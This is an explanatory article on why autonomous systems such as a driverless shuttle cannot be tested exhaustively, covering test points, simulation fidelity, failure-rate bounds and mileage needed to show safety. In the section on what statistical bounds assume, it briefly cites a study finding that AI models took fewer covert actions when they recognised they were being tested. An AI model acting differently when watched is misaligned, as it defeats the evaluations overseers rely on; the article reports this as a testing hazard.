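# Limits of exhaustive testing for autonomous systems, and how tests are chosen when people can assess only some of the results

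## What is a test point?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that observes its surroundings and chooses its actions without continuous human control. Testing one means running it under chosen conditions, recording what it does and deciding whether that was good enough. Each specified set of conditions is a test point.

The term "autonomous system" covers more than driverless cars and military drones. In *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems*, Song, Engström and Runeson (2021) reviewed 45 papers and spoke with only 13 practitioners and researchers, who came from several industries. Most agreed that an autonomous system performs tasks in an unstructured environment without human supervision, and that it need not have a physical body, so software that trades in an investment market can qualify. They disagreed about whether a system that only follows fixed rules counts or whether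 it must also learn from experience. This matters for testing because a system that keeps learning after release may later respond differently to the same input, and an old test result may then no longer describe it.

### What the operator used to do

A bus driver brakes earlier in rain and slows down on seeing a child near the kerb, before the child has moved. People who test an ordinary bus can concentrate on the brakes and steering because the driver adapts to the conditions. Without a driver, the bus has to detect the rain and the child and change its own behaviour. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) identifies this as the source of extra work for testers, who must now examine how well the system handles the changing conditions that an operator used to handle.

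The guidebook divides that job into a loop of four activities: observe, orient, decide and act. Sensors collect data about the surroundings, software interprets the data, other software selects a response, and motors or brakes carry it out. A fault in one part affects the others. If a camera reports a pedestrian a fifth of a second late, a vehicle moving at 20 kilometres an hour will brake a metre too late, even if its braking decision is sound. Testers therefore cannot infer that the whole vehicle works just because each component passed its own test.

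Responsibility for safety also moves from the user to the designers, developers and testers, along with a good deal of unwritten knowledge. Human operators use common sense to fill gaps in their instructions, but engineers have to make everything explicit for a machine, which they find hard. The Department of Defense gives the example of a robot arm that has to pick up a tool without bumping into things. A team might write that the arm shall not contact objects and that it shall grasp the tool, but no arm can meet both requirements.

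### A shuttle at a crossing

The running example is invented, including its figures. A small driverless shuttle follows a fixed route through a town and approaches a pedestrian crossing that has someone on or beside it. Its testers have picked ten factors (conditions that can vary) and given each one four levels (the values it takes in testing).

| Factor | Four levels (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Light | daylight, dusk, night with street lamps, night without |
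| Rain | none, light, steady, heavy |
| Road surface | dry, wet, covered in leaves, icy |
| Pedestrian speed | standing, slow walk, brisk walk, run |
| Hidden sightlines | clear view, parked car, parked van, row of parked vans |
| Pedestrian's path | from the near kerb, from the far kerb, diagonal, turning back halfway |
| Shuttle speed | 10, 15, 20 or 25 km/h |
| Passenger load | empty, one third full, two thirds full, full |
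| Other traffic | none, car close behind, oncoming car, cyclist alongside |
| Camera lenses | clean, wet, dirty, one blocked |

A test point combines one level from each row of the table. For example, one test point has a shuttle two thirds full travelling at 20 km/h at dusk, in heavy rain on a wet road, with clean lenses and a cyclist alongside, when a pedestrian walking briskly steps out from the near kerb behind a parked van. The table allows more than a million test points, though a few make little sense, such as those with heavy rain on a dry road.

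A run is a failure if the shuttle does not give way safely to the pedestrian. Assume that about one run in 10,000 is a failure when conditions occur as often as they would in real service. The testers do not know this rate.

A test point fixes the conditions of a test, while a scenario is a sequence of events over time that the system must handle. For example, the pedestrian steps out, hesitates on noticing the shuttle, then hurries across. Testers can run one scenario at many test points by changing the light or the rain. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the European Union, divides scenarios into nominal, critical and failure scenarios. Nominal scenarios are reasonably foreseeable, uneventful encounters in normal driving. Critical scenarios involve very unlikely conditions, or conditions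 that expose a weakness in the system, such as low sun glaring into a camera. In failure scenarios, a component of the vehicle or its driving system breaks down.

The table also leaves out most of the shuttle's internal state. Its software may be tracking three other people when the pedestrian appears, or may have just restarted after a stop. The state space is the set of all combinations of outside conditions and internal states that the system could be in. The Department of Defense uses the term more narrowly, for the range of conditions in a simulation. Two runs at the same test point can begin in different internal states and end differently, so passing once does not guarantee passing again.

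Testers use two further ideas to decide which parts of that space to focus on. The first is the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. Under the EU regulation, it can include limits on weather, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. ASAM, a standards body for vehicle development and testing, gives an example close to this one, of low-speed shuttles on predefined urban routes among pedestrians and cyclists. If the shuttle's makers exclude icy roads from the domain, they don't have to show that it drives well on ice, but they still have to show what it does when ice appears halfway along the route. The EU rules therefore have authorities check scenarios in which a vehicle reaches the boundary of its domain.

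An operational profile records how often each condition occurs in real use. Suppose heavy rain accompanies 2% of the shuttle's approaches to the crossing. If every failure happened in heavy rain, the overall failure rate of one in 10,000 would mean a rate of one in 200 in heavy rain. The design domain would show only that heavy rain is permitted, so people would also need the profile to work out how far the risk in rain exceeds the overall rate.

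### One test point, from choice to conclusion

Take the rainy dusk with the parked van and follow it through the five steps of a test.

The testers first choose the conditions. They can choose only conditions that someone has thought to list, and the table leaves out umbrellas and prams, for example. The levels are also coarse, since "heavy" rain includes both downpours and cloudbursts. The Department of Defense names ten weather factors, including humidity, wind, sun angle and visibility, in addition to terrain, bystanders and adversaries.

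Next they run the shuttle, in a simulation or on a track. Methods that cover many conditions do so by simplifying the world, while the most accurate trials are slow and expensive and cover few conditions. A simulation's fidelity is how closely it reproduces what would happen in the real world. For example, a simulated van blocks the camera's view exactly as the programmer drew it, but simulated rain may not scatter light as real rain does.

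They then record the response. Position, speed and braking force are easy to log. It is harder to find out what the software identified the pedestrian as, and that can matter more. If the shuttle stopped in good time because its software mistook the van's shadow for a wall, a log of its movements would show a correct stop. The Department of Defense warns that evaluators cannot properly describe how far anyone should trust a system if they have little data on its internal states and decisions.

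Fourth, a person, rule or program must judge the response. Testers call this judge an oracle. If the shuttle stopped 40 centimetres short of the pedestrian but braked so hard that a standing passenger grabbed a rail, a program that checks only for contact would pass the run. A safety engineer might fail it, and two engineers might disagree. In 2021 Song and colleagues listed the choice of oracle among the issues that still had no settled standard or guideline for autonomous systems.

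Finally, the testers draw a conclusion, which has to apply beyond the run itself because the result of one simulated evening is of little interest alone. How broadly it can apply depends on how they chose the point and what else they tested. One pass supports a claim about this walker behind this van, but only weakly supports a claim about parked vans in general.

Some of these steps are easier to automate than others. A program can generate combinations from the table, run each in simulation and store the logs overnight. Song and colleagues listed automatic monitoring, data recording and failure reports as advantages of simulation. Judging the responses is easy to automate only when someone can write down the standard in advance, such as whether the vehicle hit anything or crossed a line. When an acceptable response depends on what a sensible driver would have done, a person usually has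 to review the run, or have reviewed enough similar runs to write a reliable rule. Computers can therefore record responses much faster than people can judge them.

### Who the assessors are

Assessors, the people who judge test results, answer different questions. The developer's engineers want to know why the shuttle braked late and whether to change the design. They need the internal logs, and a single odd run may be worth a week of their time.

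Independent testers work apart from the developer and decide what the evidence supports. According to the Department of Defense, developers of frequently updated software need answers quickly, but testers who hurry their answers can lose credibility.

A regulator decides whether the vehicle may go into service. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) explains how this works for type approval, the official clearance of a vehicle design. The manufacturer submits documents and test results. The approval authority evaluates whether this evidence is correct and complete, using spot checks to see whether the safety argument is logical and the test plans cover a reasonable range of scenarios. It also selects some functions to test on a track and checks the vehicle's general behaviour in real traffic, either directly or through a technical service, an organisation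 that performs or witnesses tests on its behalf. The authority therefore examines a small part of the manufacturer's work itself and forms a judgement about the rest.

The standard behind that view is comparative. Under the EU regulation, a risk is unreasonable if it exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted global regulations with a similar standard in June 2026. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that an automated system must match or exceed a competent human driver, and that manufacturers must support their case with simulation, track tests and real-world trials. However, according to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, a website on vehicle regulation, Japan's representative explained in March that the drafts relied less on strict test methods and pass/fail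 criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring in service and the safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and judging one takes a different skill from judging a measurement such as braking distance.

Weapons also have legal reviewers, who must decide whether a system's intended use would comply with international law. They need to know what the system does around civilians as well as how often it hits its target. In the United States, autonomous weapons also need approval from two under secretaries of defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. These officials look for a rigorous engineering and testing process, and their approval is separate from a legal opinion.

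### Three purposes of testing

Testers run a system to find faults, estimate its failure rate, or show that it meets a requirement. Each purpose calls for its own way of choosing test points, and a set chosen for one purpose can give very misleading results when used for another.

To find faults, testers choose conditions in which failure is more likely. One practitioner told Song and colleagues that teams should put most of their effort into worst-case scenarios, since they cannot cover everything. For the shuttle, that means testing at dusk, with parked vans and people running. Suppose 1,000 such runs produce 20 failures. The engineers then have 20 recordings to study, though all 20 may come from the same fault. But the 2% failure rate in those runs is 200 times the rate assumed for real service. It reflects the difficult conditions the testers chose, so it is not an estimate of the shuttle's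 failure rate in service.

In the software reliability lecture slides *INF4290 SRE*, Briand (2010) tells testers to estimate the failure rate by modelling how people will use the system and selecting test cases at random from that model. Most of the shuttle's test runs would then take place in ordinary weather with a clear view, as most of its working trips do. This is a poor way to find faults, because if the shuttle fails on average once in 10,000 runs, about 90% of batches of 1,000 random runs would contain no failure.

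A requirement is narrower. It might state that the shuttle shall stop before the line from 20 km/h on a wet road with the pedestrian in full view. Testers set up those conditions, repeat the run as often as the requirement specifies and compare the results with its text. A pass shows that the shuttle met the requirement in those conditions, but not how it would behave if a van blocked the view. A pass is also only as informative as the requirement's wording, which is often vague or incomplete for autonomous behaviour.

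Real approvals mix these purposes. Ciuffo and colleagues reproduce the EU requirement that a manufacturer show no increase in risk compared with manually driven vehicles, either overall or in any safety-relevant scenario. The overall comparison depends on how often each condition occurs, so it suits runs drawn from the operational profile. The comparison by scenario needs enough runs in every relevant scenario, however rare. A manufacturer that tested strictly in proportion to use could have thousands of runs on dry afternoons but only three in which a pedestrian sprints out from behind a van at night.

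## How many situations are there, and how many can be tested and recorded?

Before testers can decide how many times to run each scenario, they need to know how many combinations of conditions there are. With a table like the shuttle's, they multiply the numbers of levels together. Ten factors with four levels each give 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576 test points. Each additional four-level factor multiplies the total by four, so twenty factors give 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. Even if 99% of those combinations were impossible and could be removed, about 11 billion would remain.

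The Department of Defense guidebook estimates that an autonomous system may meet billions to trillions of conditions and scenarios. It gives no calculation, but its lists of factors make the figure plausible. Besides the ten weather factors, it lists eight features of terrain, such as vegetation, elevation and surface hardness, and seven kinds of background clutter, such as wildlife and intruders. With only three levels each, those 25 factors give about 850 billion combinations. Adversaries and teammates add more, and the same elements at different distances or in different quantities are in effect new inputs.

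### What the count leaves out

The four shuttle speeds in the table represent every speed from 10 to 25 km/h. If the software has a fault that appears only between 17 and 18 km/h, testers could run all million points without triggering it.

The table also has no row for the order and timing of events. A cyclist may draw level with the shuttle before or after the pedestrian turns back. If five events can each begin in any half-second of a ten-second approach, a single test point has 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible timings, which is more than the number of test points in the table.

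The software's memory adds more combinations. Twenty yes-or-no items, such as whether it lost sight of someone in the last few seconds, have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible settings. The original table is the same size, so multiplying the two gives 1.1 trillion combinations. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) call this growth in the combinations of inputs, memory contents, missions and possible actions "state-space explosion". They wrote for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the US government. They think the growth is even faster when a machine shares its decisions with a person.

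One run per test point may not be enough. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a small model car eight times round the same track with the obstacles in the same places, and it failed four times. A tester who ran it only once would have had an even chance of recording a pass. Running each shuttle test point ten times would take more than ten million runs.

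### Testing a few points and filling in the rest

Engineers have always faced more conditions than they could test, and for many machines they had theory to fill the gaps. For example, a shuttle that brakes at a steady 3 metres per second squared stops in a distance of v²/(2a), where v is its initial speed and a its deceleration. Testers who measure 1.3 metres from 10 km/h and 5.1 metres from 20 km/h can see that the formula fits and use it to interpolate between those speeds, predicting 2.9 metres from 15 km/h without testing it. Predicting 8 metres from 25 km/h is extrapolation, which is riskier because the tyres might begin to slide at speeds outside the tested range.

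This method is less reliable for systems with learned components. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page on current test policy, explains that comprehensive testing of a system with a large state space is feasible only if testers can describe its performance well enough to interpolate and extrapolate. Machine-learning systems often respond chaotically to small changes in input, and no underlying theory predicts what they will do between two tested points. The shuttle's camera software might detect a half-hidden pedestrian at 10 km/h and at 20 km/h but miss the same person at 15 km/h, because the shuttle reaches the van at a slightly different moment, when the visible part of the person's body has a slightly different outline.

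The brakes still follow the formula, so testers can interpolate the stopping distance once the software applies the brakes, but they cannot safely interpolate when it will apply them. They could test closely spaced speeds to find out whether the software's response changes smoothly, but this uses up the runs that interpolation was supposed to save.

Testing every combination of a set of conditions can show how poorly good results carry over to new conditions. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, tested a learned controller for the J-turn, in which a car reverses at speed and spins through 180 degrees. The controller had succeeded in 90.11% of trials in the conditions used to develop it, on dry asphalt from one starting state. The researchers then simulated all 1,152 combinations of four kinds of weather,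 four waiting times before the start, four reverse speeds, three steering thresholds, day or night, and three lengths of follow-up. The car completed the turn in 215 trials, and in 195 of those (16.9% of all trials) it was also steady enough at the end for normal driving to resume. In 299 trials it turned less than 30 degrees.

The drop from 90% to 17% overstates the effect of new surroundings. The reverse speeds and steering thresholds are settings of the controller itself, so many of the trials ran it with values that its developers had not chosen. The grid also gives every combination equal weight, however rare it would be on a road. Even so, a tester who had seen only the original result would have had no grounds for predicting how the controller behaves at nearby points in the grid. Lighting and follow-up time were included to check the set-up and should have made no difference. Without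 them, the grid has 192 combinations.

### Would a random sample be enough?

Sparrow and colleagues hold that any attempt to list the states of an autonomous system is "doomed to failure". They argue that testers cannot solve the problem by sampling states, as a pollster samples a population, because the distributions to sample from are likely to be unknown, even without an adversary. They add that designed experiments, which use statistical rules to choose a small set of combinations, cannot guarantee adequate coverage because the responses are too complex and nonlinear.

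There are too many combinations to list, but the argument against sampling rests on the unknown distributions, because a random sample can work however many combinations there are. If a system fails at a rate p and testers make n independent random runs, the standard error of their estimate is √(p(1−p)/n), which does not depend on the number of possible combinations. A tester who could draw runs from the true operational profile would estimate the overall failure rate just as precisely with 4²⁰ combinations as with 4¹⁰.

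Often the profile is neither known nor unknown but somewhere in between. Suppose, with invented figures again, that the shuttle's operator has good records of rain and parked vans but only a rough idea of how often pedestrians turn back halfway: somewhere between 0.1% and 1% of approaches. Suppose also that testers have found that the shuttle fails in one in 100 of those approaches and in one in 20,000 of all others. If s is the share of approaches in which someone turns back, the overall failure rate is

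s × 1/100 + (1 − s) × 1/20,000.

This runs from about one in 17,000 when s is 0.1% to about one in 6,700 when s is 1%. The rate assumed for the running example, one in 10,000, lies between them. The operator can tell from this range that the shuttle meets a limit of one failure in 5,000 approaches, but not whether it meets a limit of one in 10,000. The operator could narrow the range cheaply by putting a camera at the crossing and counting the people who turn back.

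Separate records of each factor can still mislead. If there is heavy rain in 2% of approaches and a running pedestrian in 5%, both occur in 0.1% of approaches, provided they are independent. But people are more likely to run in the rain, and if every approach in heavy rain involved a running pedestrian, the figure would be 2%, twenty times as high. The operator therefore needs records of combinations, at least for conditions that look dangerous together. Records don't help with conditions that nobody thought to list, or with habits that change once the service starts, such as when local children learn that the shuttle always stops for them.

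The argument is therefore strongest for the military systems that Sparrow and colleagues had in mind. An enemy who discovers that smoke confuses a drone's camera will use smoke often, even if it was rare in last year's records. The argument is weaker for a shuttle on one fixed route, because the operator can measure much of the profile before anyone rides in it. A known profile would still give only an average, and engineers would want to know why the shuttle failed. Sparrow and colleagues propose recording the system's internal decisions, searching for problem areas and building a case from all the evidence. They give the example of weapons containing explosives, which the military fields after analysis puts the chance of a catastrophe below one in a million or one in ten million. These limits are too low to confirm by testing alone.

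### What a testing budget buys

A live test of the shuttle takes time to set up, run and reset. The table below assumes either 20 live tests or a million simulated runs a day.

| Combinations (illustrative) | 20 live tests a day | 1 million simulated runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| Ten factors, 4¹⁰ | about 144 years | about 1 day |
| Twenty factors, 4²⁰ | about 150 million years | about 3,000 years |

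Large companies can do more than 20 a day, but not enough to fill the ten-factor table. According to *Industry Best Practices in Robotics Software Engineering* (2022), the driverless-car company Waymo had by then completed more than 40,000 unique scenarios on closed courses. If each scenario counts as one test point, they would fill less than 4% of the table.

A million simulated runs a day is a demanding assumption. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, timed simple and detailed simulators while developing a search that uses both. The simple ones give the driving software the true positions of obstacles, while the detailed ones generate sensor data and model the physics more fully. When a vehicle had to brake for a pedestrian, a test took an average of about 16 seconds in the simple simulator and 30 in the detailed one. For a motorway lane change with different software,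 the averages were 80 and 320 seconds. A million runs a day would need about 190 computers like those in the study running around the clock at 16 seconds a test, or about 3,700 at 320 seconds.

A few more factors can cancel out a large increase in computing power. A thousand times the computing power would cut the 3,000 years in the table to three. Adding five factors with four levels each would multiply the number of situations by 4⁵, or 1,024, and bring the time back to about 3,000 years.

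### Recording the runs

Each run also produces data. If the shuttle logs 200 signals, such as speed, brake pressure and the estimated position of each pedestrian, at 10 readings a second for 60 seconds, one run produces 120,000 values, or just under a megabyte at eight bytes a value. A million runs produce 120 billion values, or about a terabyte. An ordinary disk can therefore hold the numerical data for the ten-factor table, but the twenty-factor table would need about a million such disks.

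The camera on Lambertenghi and colleagues' model car took 20 pictures a second, each about 800 kilobytes after compression. One minute of images takes up 960 megabytes, a thousand times as much as the shuttle's numerical log. A million one-minute runs would fill nearly a petabyte with images from one camera, while twenty live tests a day would produce only about 19 gigabytes. A sensible team would keep every image from its live tests, which it can never repeat exactly. For most simulated runs, it would store only the settings and generate the images again when needed. Regenerating them works only if the simulator gives the same result each time, and some simulators do not.

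Logging less often saves space but can miss brief errors. At 10 readings a second, a shuttle travelling at 20 km/h moves 56 centimetres between readings. If the software loses track of a pedestrian for a twentieth of a second, the log may not show it.

### Trading numbers for fidelity

Several types of test combine real and simulated parts, falling between a pure simulation and a live trial. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) define the usual ones in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies. They warn that the names do not specify exactly which parts are real, so testers have to state that separately.

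| Set-up | What is real | What is simulated | What mainly limits the number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software in the loop | the driving software | vehicle, sensors and street | computing power |
| Hardware in the loop | also some equipment, such as the control computer | the inputs or surroundings | test benches and clock time |
| Vehicle in the loop | a whole vehicle | some or all of its surroundings | vehicles, track space and staff |
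| Live trial | vehicle and surroundings | nothing, apart from props | all of these, plus weather and safety |

Testers can often run software faster than real time, but tests that include a physical computer or motor have to run in real time. A bench that runs one-minute tests without a pause completes 1,440 a day and would need two years to cover the ten-factor table. It can, however, reveal faults that don't occur in a pure simulation, such as a control computer that overheats and responds late. Live trials add real rain and reflections, but the team has to wait for suitable weather. For safety, the most important live trials use a dummy in place of a child, so even they are partly artificial.

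The Department of Defense guidebook recommends simulation as a complement to live testing and warns against using it as a replacement. The share of testing that can safely be done in simulation depends on how well simulated results predict physical ones.

### How well simulated results predict physical ones

If a simulator is easier for the system than reality, testers miss failures and gain false confidence. If it is harder, the tests produce false alarms, and engineers waste time on faults that the real system does not have. The model-car experiments of Lambertenghi and colleagues produced both errors with the same simulator.

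They used two kinds of driving software. The modular software had separate parts for detecting obstacles with a laser-type distance sensor, planning a path and steering. The end-to-end software was a single neural network that turned camera images into driving commands. The researchers ran matched tests in four settings: in software, on the real car with simulated sensor data, on the real car with virtual objects added to its real sensor data, and entirely in reality. Every run on an easy track succeeded. They then put one obstacle on a bend and another just after it, and later moved the car to an unfamiliar room.

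| Software and track | Failures in reality | In software only | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, mixed sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, obstacles at the bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, obstacles at the bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |

To find the cause of the hidden failures, the researchers bypassed the modular system's sensing and gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. All eight real runs then succeeded. The simulated distance data had been too clean to reveal a weakness in the sensing. The runs were few, the car was toy-sized and the simulator's graphics were not fully realistic, so the failure rates mean little for a full-sized shuttle. But a team could not have corrected for this simulator's errors by assuming it was always too lenient or always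 too strict, because the direction of the error changed with the software and the room.

Few studies have checked whether simulated tests give the right verdicts, so researchers know less about this than about whether simulated images look right. Of the 235 studies in the 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 107 compared sensor data or what the software perceived, 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions, and only eight reported pass/fail or disengagement rates (how often a human had to take over).

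In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied smart homes, where software agents switch devices on and off. They ran 240 matched trials with lights in a simulator and in a real home. The simulator passed all 240. In 42 of the real trials, a camera showed that the light had not yet responded when it was checked, a fraction of a second after the command. Every light eventually reached the correct state, so a slightly later check would have found nothing wrong. Such a delay is harmless for a lamp but could be dangerous in a shuttle's brakes.

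Zhan and colleagues also ran a second simulator on 160 of the cases. It gave the same result as the first on every case both could evaluate, so it caught none of the failures the first had missed. Simulators may agree only because they simplify the world in the same way. Disagreement is at least a warning, and it can be common. Sorokin and colleagues' simple and detailed simulators agreed on 62% to 79% of scenarios. The smart-home results apply only to the declared mix of scenarios and to one home's equipment. At two other sites, the researchers tested devices that reported a change only after confirming it, and the reported and final states matched the simulator's result every time.

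A simulator can also be accurate for one quantity and inaccurate for another. When Chandra Shekar and colleagues performed J-turns with a real Mini Cooper, the change in heading, sideways slip and rate of turn relative to speed matched the simulation, but the forces and body roll did not. Similarly, a shuttle team might be able to trust simulated stopping positions but have no basis for saying whether a standing passenger would fall.

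Robotics researchers report much more encouraging figures, usually as a correlation, r, between simulated and real success rates across several control programs. A value of 1 means the results lie exactly on a rising straight line. In *RoboWorld* (2026), r was 0.989 for eight programs, and simulating all the tests took 100 hours of processor time. In *MolmoSpaces* (2026), r was 0.96 against 752 real picking tasks. In *DREAM* (2026), r was 0.98 and 0.99 for three programs and two tasks.

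Such figures are good evidence that a simulator can help a developer choose the best of several programs, but weak evidence about how safe any one of them is. In the *DREAM* experiments, the simulator ranked the programs perfectly, but simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below real success in all but one case. A bias of ten points is a thousand times the shuttle's assumed failure rate of 0.01%. As *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points out, the correlation also becomes unstable when the programs have similar real success rates, and it does not directly show whether the simulator ranks them correctly.

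The shuttle team wants to know the real failure rate of its one system. For that it needs pairs of live tests and simulated runs under the same conditions. One simple method is to estimate the failure rate from many simulated runs, then add the difference between the real and simulated failure rates in the pairs. If 3% of a large set of difficult simulated runs fail, and in 100 pairs the simulation fails twice and the real shuttle four times, the corrected estimate is 3% plus 2 percentage points, or 5%.

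The benefit of extra simulated runs again depends on r, this time calculated run by run for the one system. With the best weighting and unlimited simulation, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − r² times the variance from live tests alone. At r = 0.9, 100 live tests combined with simulation give about the same precision as 526 live tests alone. At r = 0.3, they give about the same precision as 110, however many simulated runs the team adds. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes experiments with a method called SureSim that fit this pattern. Where simulated outcomes predicted real ones poorly, adding simulated runs made the estimate no more precise than the live trials alone.

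## How much failure-free operation would show that a system is safe?

Suppose the shuttle approaches the crossing n times and gives way safely every time. If each approach has the same chance p of failure, and the approaches are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. A long clean record is very unlikely when p is high, so it is evidence against high values of p. To find the highest failure rate that is still believable at 95% confidence, testers solve

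(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 1,000 clean approaches, testers can conclude that the failure rate is below about three in 1,000. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean approaches, or about four years at 20 live tests a day.

The 95% means that a shuttle with a failure rate above the bound would fail at least once in at least 95% of such trials. Testers can't conclude from this alone that there is a 95% chance this shuttle's failure rate is below the bound, because they would also need to know how likely the various failure rates were before the trial.

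A system has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. The shuttle in the running example fails once in 10,000 approaches, so it has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would need a true failure rate of about one in 285,000. A record that includes a failure can still support the same limit if it is longer. The bound rises to about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two, so 47,000 approaches with one failure support the same limit as 30,000 with none, if the testers set their stopping rule in advance.

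### What the bound assumes

The test conditions have to occur as often as they would in service, so the bound does not apply to a shuttle that runs in the rain but was tested only in dry weather. Testers can deliberately include extra rain if they then weight the results back to the operational profile, a technique called importance sampling. Some software can also distinguish a test from real use. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that AI models took fewer covert actions when they recognised a test.

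The approaches also have to be independent. Testers learn less from fifty approaches during one rainstorm, with the same puddles and parked van, than from fifty approaches spread over a year.

Someone or something has to detect every failure. If the oracle misses half of them, 30,000 approaches with no detected failures support a limit of only one failure in 5,000. The system also has to stay the same throughout, which is not true of software that receives regular updates.

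### Failure rates too low to measure

Aircraft controls have to meet much stricter limits than one in 10,000. In 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test for a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this limit fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.1 million years. Even 10,000 copies running at once would need about 114 years to produce one expected failure. Confirming the limit with no failures would take three times as long, about 342 years. Such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten copies.

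Running software faster than real time shortens testing if the software receives few inputs. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program that receives one input a day could be tested in only about 1.3 years at a tenth of a second per input. But a flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, which leaves little idle time to skip. Testers also have to decide whether each output was correct, which often takes longer than running the program.

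Reliability growth models appear to avoid the long wait. Developers fix faults as they find them, so the failure rate should fall during testing. The models fit a curve to that fall to predict the failure rate after the latest fix. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. The fitted curve implied that each fix cut the rate to about a quarter of its previous value. At ten inputs a second, the limit for a ten-hour mission is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ failures per input. The model predicted that the program would reach this limit after 23 fixes.

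Developers have to find a fault before they can fix it, and the last faults appear least often. The 23rd fault would appear about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, or once in 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. For the six programs, the estimated wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the curve holds for failure rates more than a hundred billion times lower than any in the data, and that no fix introduces a new fault.

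In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini instead asked how much a period of operation should raise the confidence people already had in a system. Strigini (2025) recalls in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that their example was commercial aviation. For a limit of one accident in a billion hours, the flying done before certification adds almost nothing to people's initial confidence.

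A failure-free record is, by itself, weak evidence that a system will run much longer without failing. Suppose people know nothing about the failure rate and treat every value as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is then t/(t + s). So after 10,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 10,000 is 50%, but the chance of another million is only about 1%. Confidence in a billion failure-free hours has to come from other evidence, such as analysis of the design. Littlewood and Strigini argued that the other evidence people offered was too weak to make claims of such reliability plausible.

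### How many miles without a death?

Fatal crashes are more common than the failures aircraft designers worry about, but still rare per mile. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by the benchmark rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years.

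Estimating the rate takes far longer, because the precision of an estimate depends on the number of deaths. With x deaths, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimate. Reducing it to 20% would take 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving at the benchmark rate.

Comparing a fleet with human drivers is harder still when the two rates are close. If λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ the fleet's true rate, the distance needed is about

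λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))².

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. A fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers would need to drive about 11 billion miles, and one that is only 5% safer would need 215 billion. Without the 0.842, the figure for the 20% safer fleet falls to 5 billion miles, but a study of that length would miss the improvement half the time.

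| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the benchmark, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the benchmark | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), the later journal version, gives the same overall range, from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles. But the benchmark death rate changes, and the 2024 US rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, quoted in Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, would lower the 275 million miles to about 252 million.

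A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, but a fleet of that size is already in mass use. Derek Jones gave this calculation in an exchange with Strigini on a system-safety mailing list, where he called the 400 years that 100 cars would need "just silly". Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether a vehicle is safe enough to allow into mass use. He compared this with the approval of airliners. Statistics show that most large types have had few accidents, but a regulator has to decide whether a new type will be one of the exceptions before it has carried any passengers.

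### Waymo's record

Waymo now has enough mileage to test some of these calculations. Waymo (2026) counted more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, and was adding over four million a week. Its later figures give 271.3 million by the end of June. *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026) reports that the total had passed 300 million by late October.

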